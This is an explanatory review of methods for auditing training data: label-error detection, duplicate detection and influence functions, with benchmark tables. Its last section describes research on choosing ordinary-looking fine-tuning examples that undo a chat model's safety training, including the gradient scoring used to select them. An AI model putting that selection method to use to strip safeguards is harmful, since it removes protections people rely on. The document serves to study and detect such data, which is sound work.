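Suppose there are 100 cats and 100 dogs, and people have labeled 20 of the cats "dog" and 30 of the dogs "cat". Every cat has a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and every dog has a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". The threshold for "cat" is then (80 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.3) / 110 = 0.66, and the threshold for "dog" is (70 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.2) / 90 = 0.59. Every cat reaches only the threshold for "cat", and every dog reaches only the threshold for "dog", so the table contains all 50 errors and no false alarms.

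The paper also proves a version of its result that allows the classifier's probabilities to be somewhat wrong, because a small error matters only if it moves an example across a threshold.

Real label errors often break the first condition, because annotators are more likely to mislabel a cat that looks like a dog. If they label every hairless cat "dog", the classifier will learn the mistake and also predict "dog" for these cats, as will a neighbour vote.

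### The audit of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to look for errors in ten popular datasets. For each dataset, they tried several common models and kept the one with the highest cross-validated accuracy.

They then hired workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Five workers saw each flagged example, along with clear examples of the recorded label and of the label the classifier preferred. Each worker said whether the flagged example showed the recorded label, the classifier's label, both or neither. The researchers counted the recorded label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose it. QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews had too many flagged examples to check them all, so workers saw a random sample.

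| Dataset | Contents | Flagged | Confirmed, of those checked | Estimated errors in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs of objects | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (validation) | everyday objects | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
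| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, although Gröger and colleagues cite it as 3.4%. The true rate could be higher, because nobody checked the examples that confident learning had not flagged. For the same reason, the audit shows how often a flag was right but not how many errors the method missed.

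The definition of an error was also broad. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, most workers preferred the classifier's label in 1,428 cases and neither label in 293. In 597 cases, most workers saw both objects in the picture, so the recorded label was more incomplete than wrong. The workers reached no majority in the other 598. Leaving out the pictures that showed both objects lowers ImageNet's error rate from 5.8% to 4.6%, and counting only the cases where most workers preferred the classifier's label lowers it to 2.9%. On IMDB, 552 of the 725 errors were reviews that the workers couldn't agree on.

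Many false alarms were unusual pictures with correct labels, such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine or an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. Confident learning can therefore wrongly flag rare examples, just as a map can.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) independently compared the CIFAR-10 images that confident learning flagged as mislabeled with CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each test image. The flagged images did not match the errors people recognised. This is consistent with the audit, where only 20% of the flags on CIFAR-10 were right.

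Correcting the errors did not change how models ranked on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But on the images that had been mislabeled, larger models were less accurate than smaller ones because they had learned to reproduce the annotators' systematic mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if the prevalence of originally mislabeled images rose by 6%. A developer who had only the original labels could not detect this.

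### Data maps from training dynamics

Another method tracks how a classifier's predictions change during training. In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta and colleagues record the probability the classifier assigns to each example's label after each pass through the training data. The average of these values is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. They call the plot of confidence against variability a data map.

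If a model gives a photograph's label probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 over three passes, the label's confidence is 0.13 and its variability is 0.05. The model never learns to predict this label, which is often a sign that the label is wrong. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.24, which is more typical of an ambiguous example.

A developer can collect these numbers during ordinary training with almost no extra work. But the model is trained on the same labels it is being used to check, so a powerful model may eventually memorise the wrong labels. A data map also doesn't place similar examples together, so developers can't use it to find duplicates.

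### Planted errors

Gröger and colleagues compared SelfClean with confident learning by changing 5% of the labels in three datasets. For confident learning, they computed representations with a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet with labels, then turned these into probabilities with AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers. They ran SelfClean with the same encoder and with two encoders trained on the dataset being audited, one using DINO and the other using SimCLR, which contrasts each image with other images. The table gives average precision for labels changed to a random wrong class.

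| Method | Encoder | STL-10 (everyday objects) | VinDr-BodyPartXR (X-rays) | DDI (skin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | ImageNet, with labels | 0.416 | 0.790 | 0.110 |
| SelfClean | ImageNet, with labels | 0.776 | 0.846 | 0.116 |
| SelfClean | the dataset itself, SimCLR | 0.274 | 0.622 | 0.083 |
| SelfClean | the dataset itself, DINO | 0.542 | 0.881 | 0.135 |

Whether SelfClean did better than confident learning depended on its encoder. It did better on all three datasets with two of its encoders, and worse on all three with SimCLR. The order was the same when the researchers chose wrong labels in proportion to class frequency.

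When SelfClean and confident learning use the same encoder, SelfClean has a large lead only on STL-10, whose pictures come from ImageNet. When the researchers changed 10% of the labels instead of 5%, confident learning was slightly ahead in three of the six same-encoder tests, two on X-rays and one on skin images.

The number of classes matters too. On about 500 skin photographs with planted errors, confident learning had an AUROC of 0.80 with three broad categories and 0.85 with nine, slightly above SelfClean with the same encoder (0.77 and 0.81). With 104 specific diagnoses, it fell to 0.46, worse than guessing, while SelfClean still scored 0.67. This is probably because there were only about five photographs per diagnosis, so the classifier had very little to learn from and each threshold was an average of a few unreliable probabilities. SelfClean can identify a correct label from a single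 close neighbour that shares it.

In these tests, a program changes labels at random, which favors confident learning because the mistakes then depend only on the class, as its guarantee requires. Human mistakes are concentrated on difficult images, so the methods also need to be tested on human errors.

### Errors that people had verified

Gröger and colleagues tested natural errors using existing checks of ImageNet and Food-101N. In these tests, SelfClean used an encoder trained with DINO on each dataset, while confident learning and FastDup, another data-cleaning tool, used the ImageNet encoder.

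| Method | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: average precision | Food-101N: AUROC | Food-101N: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.044 | 0.500 | 0.185 |
| Confident learning | 0.466 | 0.043 | 0.610 | 0.252 |
| FastDup | 0.426 | 0.036 | 0.721 | 0.307 |
| SelfClean | 0.677 | 0.087 | 0.798 | 0.478 |

The paper's text gives SelfClean's average precision on ImageNet as 0.084 instead of 0.087. Either score is about twice that of the best competitor, confident learning. But confident learning did no better than guessing, and SelfClean's score is still low.

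Confident learning's failure on ImageNet is odd, because the verified errors all came from the 2021 audit, where confident learning had flagged every one of them. The difference must lie in how the two teams ran it. The audit used ResNet-50, while Gröger and colleagues used representations from a network about a fifth the size. They report that replacing AdaBoost with other classifiers made no significant difference, but a new classifier can't recover details that the representations lack.

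The list of errors may also be biased against SelfClean. If SelfClean highly ranked a mislabeled image that the audit had missed, the image would count as a false alarm.

Human checks of the labels each method flagged give another rough comparison on ImageNet. Workers confirmed 54% of the audit's 5,440 flags but only 36% of SelfClean's top 50. However, SelfClean's reviewers were told not to count ambiguous cases. Counting only the cases where most workers preferred the new label or rejected both lowers the audit's figure to 32%. The two methods then look about equally precise, but the audit's list was over 100 times as long, and precision usually falls further down a list. With a good classifier, confident learning may therefore be at least as good as SelfClean on ImageNet.

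The result on Food-101N is stronger evidence for SelfClean. A different team had verified the 57,608 labels for other research, so the list of errors did not come from either method. SelfClean's lead is also large, but the result doesn't show how much of it comes from the scoring and how much from the encoder, because the competing methods used a different encoder.

### CleanPatrick

The most detailed comparison on natural faults uses CleanPatrick, a set of crowdsourced judgments that Gröger and colleagues collected on Fitzpatrick17k. Earlier tests mostly used planted faults or small samples. For CleanPatrick, people checked the whole collection for off-topic images and wrong labels, and a large set of candidate pairs for duplicates.

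Items received about ten votes on average. The workers varied in skill, so instead of taking a majority, the researchers modelled the chance of a "yes" as 1 / (1 + e^(−cb)), where c is the worker's ability and b describes the item. A positive b means the item is faulty, and a b far from zero means the answer is easy to see. For an item with b = 1, a worker with ability 2 says "yes" 88% of the time, while one with ability 0 is guessing. A program estimates the abilities and the item values together from the votes, so skilled workers have more influence on the result.

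The instructions asked only for clear mistakes. If a diagnosis was unlikely but possible under special circumstances, the workers were supposed to accept it.

| Fault | Method | AUROC | Average precision | Average precision of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near duplicates | SelfClean | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| | perceptual hashing | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| | SSIM | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Off-topic | isolation forest | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
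| | SelfClean | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Label errors | SelfClean | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| | BHN | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| | confident learning | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| | NoiseRank | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

SelfClean was very good at finding duplicates, and the first 1,000 pairs it returned were all real duplicates. Perceptual hashing and SSIM, which compare the pixels more directly, had AUROCs close to chance.

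This comparison could favour SelfClean, because the researchers had used a DINO encoder to choose which pairs people would judge. They therefore had experts check 450 more pairs that were similar according to other methods. None of the 300 pairs from the two pixel methods were duplicates, but 26 of the 150 from an encoder trained with ImageNet's labels were. The original search had missed these duplicates, but adding them hardly changed SelfClean's score.

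Several classical outlier detectors had a higher AUROC than SelfClean for finding off-topic images. The best was isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each image is alone and treats images that need few splits as outliers. Among the 100 images each method ranked as most suspect, SelfClean found 52 off-topic images and isolation forest found 39. Among the top 1,000, isolation forest found 181 and SelfClean found 131. SelfClean therefore suits a reviewer who has time to check only 100 images, but isolation forest is better for checking 1,000.

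No method was much use for finding wrong labels. Even SelfClean was only a little better than guessing overall, and confident learning was slightly worse. No method found more than 35 errors among its top 100 suspects, while picking 100 images at random would find about 32.

### How many of those labels are really wrong?

These poor results may partly reflect doubtful answers in the benchmark. Three dermatologists reviewed 400 of the images whose labels the crowd had judged. They agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42, compared with 0.91 for duplicates. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before relying on such judgments.

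A majority of the experts called only 33 of the 400 labels clearly wrong. They agreed with the crowd on 67% of the images, which leaves about 132 disagreements. Even if the crowd rejected all 33 of those labels, it also rejected about 132 that the experts accepted, so the experts confirmed at most a fifth of the crowd's label errors in this sample. The model that combined the votes had estimated that only 8.4% of the crowd's verdicts on labels were wrong.

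This weakens the claim that 32% of the labels in Fitzpatrick17k are clearly wrong. But the 0.6% from SelfClean's automatic mode is probably far too low. When experts judged 50 random images for the SelfClean paper, they rejected 12% of the labels, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 6% to 24%.

Some of the gap between 0.6% and 32% arises because the automatic mode used nine broad disease categories, while CleanPatrick used 114 specific diagnoses. An image of one kind of inflammation labeled as another may therefore count as an error in CleanPatrick but not in the automatic count. The rest of the gap arises because the automatic mode flags errors conservatively and the crowd readily rejected labels.

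SelfClean's lead over confident learning also shrinks when the experts' verdicts replace the crowd's. On the 400 images, its AUROC was 0.558 and confident learning's was 0.552. SelfClean still had the higher average precision, 0.170 against 0.099, but with only 33 errors both figures are very uncertain. When Gröger and colleagues repeatedly resampled the experts and images, SelfClean's AUROC ranged from about 0.44 to 0.67 and confident learning's from 0.42 to 0.62. These results don't establish which method is better at finding the errors that experts recognise, or even that either beats guessing.

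The crowd's verdicts show a similar trend. On images with at least ten votes, which tended to be more ambiguous, SelfClean's AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.53, while confident learning's stayed at 0.48.

### The case for a better classifier

SelfClean and CleanPatrick share many authors, including Gröger, who led both, and people usually know how to get the best out of their own method. In CleanPatrick, SelfClean used an encoder trained on the skin images, while confident learning again used a small network trained on ImageNet. In their 2021 audit, confident learning's designers had tried several models for each dataset and chosen the most accurate. There is no sign of deliberate bias, since CleanPatrick's data and code are public and the paper reports several results that are unflattering to SelfClean.

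A small classifier can work well if it can tell the classes apart. On the newsgroup posts, the audit used a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and workers confirmed 88% of its flags. Representations from ImageNet, however, may not contain the fine details that separate 114 skin diseases. A fairer test, which neither paper includes, would use either a network fine-tuned on those images with cross-validation or a medical encoder for both methods.

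Confident learning's designers also have an interest in the outcome. Their 2019 paper reports that the method outperformed seven others for learning from noisy labels on CIFAR, but that test didn't measure how well it ranks suspected label errors for a reviewer.

AQuA, an independent benchmark that Goswami and colleagues published in 2023, covers more kinds of data. According to Gröger and colleagues, it adds seven patterns of wrong labels to 14 datasets of images, text and tables. Some patterns imitate disagreements between annotators, so they are more realistic than purely random changes. But these errors are still added deliberately, and the method that finds them best may not be the best at finding mistakes that people made.

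Present evidence favors SelfClean when there are many classes with few examples each, or when no accurate classifier is available. Confident learning is a strong option when a classifier already does well on the task, and it has a much longer record of finding confirmed errors, including in text. Neither has proved useful on labels as hard to judge as skin diagnoses.

### Using both

Auditors can use both methods on the same representations. They compute the representations once and use the distances between them to find duplicates and off-topic samples. They then train a simple classifier on the representations with cross-validation and pass its predicted probabilities to confident learning. Cleanlab, the open-source library that implements confident learning, supports this combination.

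Looking for duplicates first helps here, as it does with SelfClean's label scores. If two copies share a wrong label and cross-validation puts them in different folds, the classifier trains on one copy and then predicts the same wrong label for the other, so the error looks like a correct label. Keeping all copies in the same fold prevents this.

The two methods then give separate lists of suspect labels. A reviewer with little time can start with the examples on both lists, but checking every example on either list would miss fewer errors. Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence of an error if both come from the same encoder. Using a separately trained classifier for confident learning makes the lists more independent. Gröger and colleagues also suggest combining general representations with specialised detectors, but they have not tested whether this finds more errors.

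## What do influence functions add, and at what cost?

Maps and confident learning are used to find labels that seem wrong, but a wrong label may hardly affect the trained model, and a particular failure may come from a correctly labeled example. Influence functions estimate how much the model's loss on a chosen test example would change if a given training example were removed. Measuring this change directly requires removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the losses. Doing that for each of 50,000 training examples would take 50,000 extra training runs, so influence functions use gradients instead. An example's gradient is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the loss on that example would rise if that parameter increased.

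### From one training step to an influence score

Suppose a model with parameters θ takes one training step on a single example. With step size η, the parameters change by −η g_train, where g_train is the example's gradient. If the step is small, the loss on a test example changes by about

g_test · (−η g_train) = −η (g_test · g_train).

A positive dot product therefore means that the step lowers the test loss, and a negative one means that it raises it.

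*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a method called TracIn, which sums η (g_test · g_train) over the steps that used the training example. Replaying every step is impractical, so the usual version computes the dot products only at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, warns that this shortcut may make the estimates less accurate.

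TracIn measures what an example contributed during training, which isn't quite the same as what would happen without it. For that, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from a model that has reached the minimum of its average training loss, where the average gradient is zero. They give one example a small extra weight ε, which shifts the minimum by some amount Δ. At the new minimum, the gradients must balance again:

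HΔ + ε g_train ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g_train.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Removing one of n examples is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the test loss changes by about

(1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train.

A positive value means that the example was helpful, because the loss would rise without it. (Some papers use the opposite sign.)

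Here is an example with two parameters, a test gradient of (1, 2) and a Hessian with 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

| Training gradient | Dot product with test gradient | With inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | 2.5 |
| (−1, −2) | −5 | −2 |

The inverse Hessian divides the second parameter's contribution by 4. The average loss rises steeply when that parameter moves, so removing one example can't move it far. The harmful example has the larger effect according to dot products, but the helpful one has the larger effect after the correction. With 100 training examples, removing the helpful one would raise the test loss by about 0.025, and removing the harmful one would lower it by about 0.02.

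Koh and Liang checked such predictions by retraining models on handwritten digits. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones for logistic regression, a simple model that meets the assumptions of the derivation. The correlation was still 0.86 for a neural network that had not reached a minimum, though that network had only 2,616 parameters.

Measuring an example's influence by the effect of removing it can miss duplicated labeling errors. If a mislabeled photograph has a near copy with the same wrong label, deleting only one changes little, because the other remains. Garima and colleagues see an advantage in TracIn because it counts both copies' contributions to training.

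### How influence relates to a map

Influence and maps have a direct mathematical connection. The last layer of a typical classifier multiplies the representation h by a matrix of weights to get a score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p. Let y be 1 for the recorded label and 0 for every other class. The prediction error is e = p − y, and the gradient for the last layer's weights consists of every entry of e multiplied by every entry of h. For two examples, the dot product of these gradients is therefore

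(h · h′) × (e · e′).

One factor is the similarity of the representations, which a map measures (apart from their lengths), and the other is the similarity of the prediction errors. Garima and colleagues derive the same identity for any fully connected layer and use it to speed up the calculation. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) shows that several other influence methods also split into a similarity term and terms for the loss.

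The two cat photographs from the start, at (3, 4) and (4, 3), have a dot product of 24. The first is labeled "cat", and if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", its error is (−0.1, 0.1). The second gets 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". If it is also labeled "cat", its error is (−0.2, 0.2), and multiplying 24 by the dot product of the two errors gives 24 × 0.04 = 0.96. If it is mislabeled "dog", its error is (0.8, −0.8), and the result is 24 × (−0.16) = −3.84. The wrong label reverses the sign of the effect and makes it four times as large, but doesn't move either photograph on the map.

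Reversing a preference label likewise reverses the gradient without moving the texts on a map. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) adapted influence scores to preference data by replacing the ordinary loss with the preference loss. It totalled the scores over whole datasets to explain changes in traits such as truthfulness, so it doesn't test how well influence finds individual reversed labels.

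Influence can also connect examples that are far apart on a map. When Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish, some of the most helpful training images for recognising a certain fish were dogs that the network represented very differently, so a list of the fish's nearest neighbours would not include them. The formula allows this because two negative factors have a positive product.

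Influence functions are poor at detecting examples the model already predicts well. If two identical photographs each get a probability of 0.999 for their label, their errors are almost zero, and so is their influence on each other. An auditor would find the pair immediately on a representation map.

### Self-influence and wrong labels

An auditor often has no particular test example in mind, and can then use self-influence, the influence of a training example on its own loss. In the last layer, without the Hessian, self-influence is the squared length of h times the squared length of e. For the photograph at (4, 3), this is 25 × 0.08 = 2 with the label "cat" and 25 × 1.28 = 32 with the label "dog". *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a model can fit a wrong label only by making a special adjustment that other examples don't support. Ranking examples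 from highest to lowest self-influence should therefore put wrong labels near the top, along with unusual but correctly labeled examples such as the hairless cats.

The Hessian adds information about that support. The two training gradients in the worked example, (2, 1) and (−1, −2), have the same squared length, 5. With the inverse Hessian, their self-influences differ, at 4.25 and 2, because the other examples constrain the second parameter more tightly than the first.

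Koh and Liang reversed 10% of the "spam" and "not spam" labels in a set of 4,147 emails. Checking the emails in order of self-influence found the errors faster than checking those with the highest loss first, and much faster than checking in random order.

Garima and colleagues ran a harder test on CIFAR-10 photographs. They changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class to which a trained model gave the highest probability, which is closer to a human mistake than a random change. TracIn found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of its ranking. Koh and Liang's method, which the researchers had enough compute to apply only to the last layer, found less than half.

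Recent tests with planted errors show smaller differences between methods. *Integrated Influence* (2025) reports similar AUROCs for all the methods it compares on 1,000 digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The new method in *f-INE* (2025), which accounts for random variation between training runs, performed almost the same as TracIn on digits with 20% wrong labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) extends the idea to medicine and reports that chest X-rays with reversed labels tended to have a harmful influence on misclassified test images.

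Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, found that self-influence was the best of four TracIn-based signals when wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes, but did worse when errors were rare or affected only one class. None of the signals could find off-topic images. In one test, the researchers added pictures of clothing to a set of digit images and gave them a digit label. The network learned to assign that label with 100% accuracy, so its errors on the clothing were probably too small to stand out. An auditor using a map would have a good chance of noticing the clothing as a cluster.

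### Mistakes that people made

In *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested on real annotators' mistakes in CIFAR-10N and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100N. One set of CIFAR-10N labels combines several workers' answers, and the "worst" set uses a wrong answer wherever any worker gave one. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, combined | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
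|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.539 | 0.657 | 0.561 |
| LiSSA (approximate Hessian) | 0.597 | 0.658 | 0.575 |
| DataInf (approximate Hessian) | 0.585 | 0.555 | 0.537 |
| GEX | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.902 |
| FVM (the new method) | 0.961 | 0.965 | 0.908 |

The standard methods did little better than guessing. The researchers observed that influence estimates stop working once a network has fitted the wrong labels, which they attributed to sharp curvature in the loss on validation data. Part of the explanation may be simpler. A network that has memorised "dog" for a photograph of a cat has almost no prediction error on it, so the gradient in the last-layer formula nearly vanishes. Using an earlier checkpoint raised LiSSA's AUROC on the worst labels to 0.790, but the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best results, which an auditor couldn't do without the true labels.

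FVM first tunes the network on validation data with clean labels, aiming for a region of flat loss. It then computes a version of self-influence using that network and the Hessian of the validation loss. On CIFAR-10N, it does far better than SelfClean, which has an AUROC of 0.611 but doesn't use clean labels. Much of FVM's advantage may come from those labels, because a network tuned on them should have a high loss on mislabeled photographs. In this test, Ye and colleagues compared FVM only with other influence methods, so it is unclear whether ranking examples by the tuned network's loss would do as well.

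### Does it work on large language models?

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that they mostly don't. They fine-tuned two chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, which was enough to undo the models' safety training. For each harmful answer the models then gave, the researchers ranked the training examples once by influence and once by the similarity of their representations. In the table, "top example" is how often the highest-ranked example was harmful, and "top 20" is the share of the first 20 that were harmful. Random guessing would score 8% on both.

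| Method | Llama 2: top example | Llama 2: top 20 | Mistral: top example | Mistral: top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| DataInf | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Representation similarity | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |

Similarity does much better than influence, though its lead is much smaller over the top 20, and on Mistral it would have missed most of the harmful examples. The researchers give three reasons why influence fails: approximations of the inverse Hessian are poor at this scale, fine-tuning may stop far from a minimum, and a large change in parameters may not change the model's behaviour much. Llama 2's score of 0.1% is so far below chance that there may be another cause too, such as a few harmless examples that always rank first because their gradients are very large.

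The test also assumes that the harmful examples are the most influential, but doesn't check this by removing any. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, instead measured how well each method predicts the results of retraining. They fine-tuned a small language model on many subsets of the data and compared its actual losses with the predicted ones. A score of 100 means a method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the results. SafeRLHF, one of the four datasets, contains answers marked safe or unsafe.

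| Method | Based on | Average of four datasets | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS | the model's own representations | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| GTE-Small | a general text encoder | 7.7 | 26.8 |
| TracIn | gradients | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| LoGra | gradients and approximate Hessian | 18.5 | 26.8 |
| AirRep (the new method) | a text encoder trained for this purpose | 26.2 | 46.1 |

Here gradients beat ordinary representations on average, the reverse of the earlier result, but the two studies measured different things. Representation similarity is good at finding a training example that resembles a known harmful answer, while gradients are usually better at predicting how a dataset will affect a model. LoGra's predictions were still weak, and on SafeRLHF an ordinary text encoder did just as well.

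AirRep's scores suggest that representations can carry this information if someone trains the encoder to provide it. The training takes a lot of compute, since Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned 10,000 small models to learn which subsets helped. Once trained, AirRep processes examples about 80 times as fast as gradient methods.

### Shared words, long answers and cancellation

Influence scores can favour training examples that only superficially resemble the test example. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the most influential examples shared many words with the test example, and in which simple word matching traced facts to their source about as well as influence did. One remedy is to average the gradients of many test examples that show the same behaviour in different words. Kowal and colleagues go further and replace the test example with a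 direction that represents the behaviour. Representation similarity can have the same problem. In a case that Li, Zhao and colleagues present as a success, a request for instructions on insider trading matched one about identity theft, and both began "Give step-by-step instructions".

Gradient size also distorts influence scores. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that outliers with very large gradients can get too much credit. In language models, gradient size also depends on the length of the answer. Suppose each word contributes a gradient of size 1 in a direction unrelated to the others. If the loss sums over words, a 100-word answer has a gradient of size 10 and a 4-word answer has one of size 2. If the loss averages over words, the sizes are 0.1 and 0.5, which favors the short answer.

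Scaling every gradient to length 1 removes this effect, but it also makes every example's self-influence (without the Hessian) equal to 1, so self-influence can no longer rank suspect labels. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses a gentler correction on images, dividing an example's self-influence by the sum of the highest influence scores.

Many implementations save computation by using only the last layer. Yeh and colleagues found that this can make scores less informative, because many examples push the same late-layer parameters in opposite directions. Each example then seems to have a large influence, even though the pushes mostly cancel out. In a small news classifier, removing the examples ranked most harmful should have raised the correct class's score. The score rose by 0.045 on average when they ranked examples using the first layer's gradients,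 but fell by 0.032 when they used the last layer's. They caution that this may not hold for models that generate text.

### What it costs

The exact calculation is infeasible for large models. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries. Even without the Hessian, each gradient takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing the gradients for a million examples would take 14 million gigabytes.

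Koh and Liang avoided building the Hessian by computing only its products with particular gradients. Current methods also shorten the gradients. One of them, random projection, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that makes it much shorter but keeps dot products correct on average. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) reports that dropping random entries works about as well for finding reversed labels in text. Shorter gradients take less computation but give less accurate scores.

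*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss by storing each layer's projected gradient as the product of two short lists, so a 32 × 32 table takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. It similarly simplifies the Hessian by keeping only its most important directions. On GPT-2 small, an older model with 124 million parameters, LoGra took 211 seconds to score 1,000 test examples against 233,000 training examples, and nearly all of that time went to loading stored gradients. LoRIF took 7 seconds. The researchers also ran LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

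Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to compute standard influence scores for 1,000 examples, against 57 seconds to compare the examples' representations with a single direction. These times leave out the initial pass that computes a gradient for every training example, which takes substantial computation for a large model. Even without that pass, computing influence scores for a million examples would take about 13 days at the same rate. But Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors, by dropping the Hessian and using only the model's last four blocks of layers. Their scores are gradient similarities, which can rank examples but don't estimate how much removing one would change the loss.

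When the training data closely resemble the task of interest, gradients may be unnecessary. In *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that prompting a language model identified much the same useful examples as gradient methods, and that fine-tuning on either selection gave similar results.

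## Can closeness to harmful examples identify fine-tuning data that weakens safety?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning on ordinary data can partly undo this. Researchers often study the problem with two datasets of requests and answers. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples with answers from an OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 written by Databricks employees. Most of the requests are everyday tasks, such as summarising a text or listing ways to save money, but a model fine-tuned on either dataset tends to comply with more harmful requests than before.

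Comparing examples with their neighbours doesn't help find data that weakens safety. A list of saving tips is a good answer, and so are the answers around it on the map. Researchers therefore start from reference examples, usually harmful requests with answers that comply, and look for training examples with similar representations or gradients. Li, Zhao and colleagues had some success finding planted examples this way, but those were openly harmful. It is less clear that similarity to harmful text should also find harmless-looking examples that weaken safety.

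### One hundred ordinary examples

He, Xia and Henderson introduced this approach in *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024). They started with Llama 2 7B Chat, which complied with none of their 520 harmful test requests. They removed openly harmful examples and refusals from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then ranked the rest in two ways by similarity to ten answers that complied with requests about illegal activities. They compared representations at the end of each answer for one ranking, and gradients computed from each answer's first ten tokens (words or parts of words) for the other.

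To test the rankings, they fine-tuned the model on the top 100 examples and had GPT-3.5 judge its answers to the test requests. The table shows the compliance rate, which most papers call the attack success rate.

| Fine-tuned on | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| the whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

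Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples chosen by representation weakened safety at least as much as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples, which raised compliance to 65.8%. Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths questions. Compliance was 39.4% after fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca lists and 56.3% after fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca maths questions, both higher than with random examples of any type. He and colleagues suggest that training on such answers may make the model less likely to begin its replies with a refusal.

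Representations were less reliable on other data. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ranking examples by representation similarity reversed the expected order. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples most similar to the harmful references produced a compliance rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 least similar. Ranking by gradient similarity gave the expected order, with 53.4% for the most similar and 19.4% for the least similar.

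### Why the search also needs refusals

The gradient ranking worked only when it also used a set of safe references. With Alpaca ranked by similarity to the harmful references alone, the top 100 examples led to a compliance rate of 46.6% and the bottom 100 to 53.1%. On Dolly, the figures were 4.9% and 47.9%, so the examples ranked as safest were far more damaging than those ranked as most harmful.

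The safe references are the same ten requests paired with refusals. The new score for a training example is

g · g_harm − g · g_safe,

where g is the example's gradient scaled to length 1, g_harm is the average gradient of the compliant answers, and g_safe is the average gradient of the refusals. Suppose one example has dot products of 0.30 with the compliant answers and 0.28 with the refusals, and another has 0.20 and 0.05. The harmful references alone would rank the first example as riskier, but its score is only 0.02, while the other's is 0.15.

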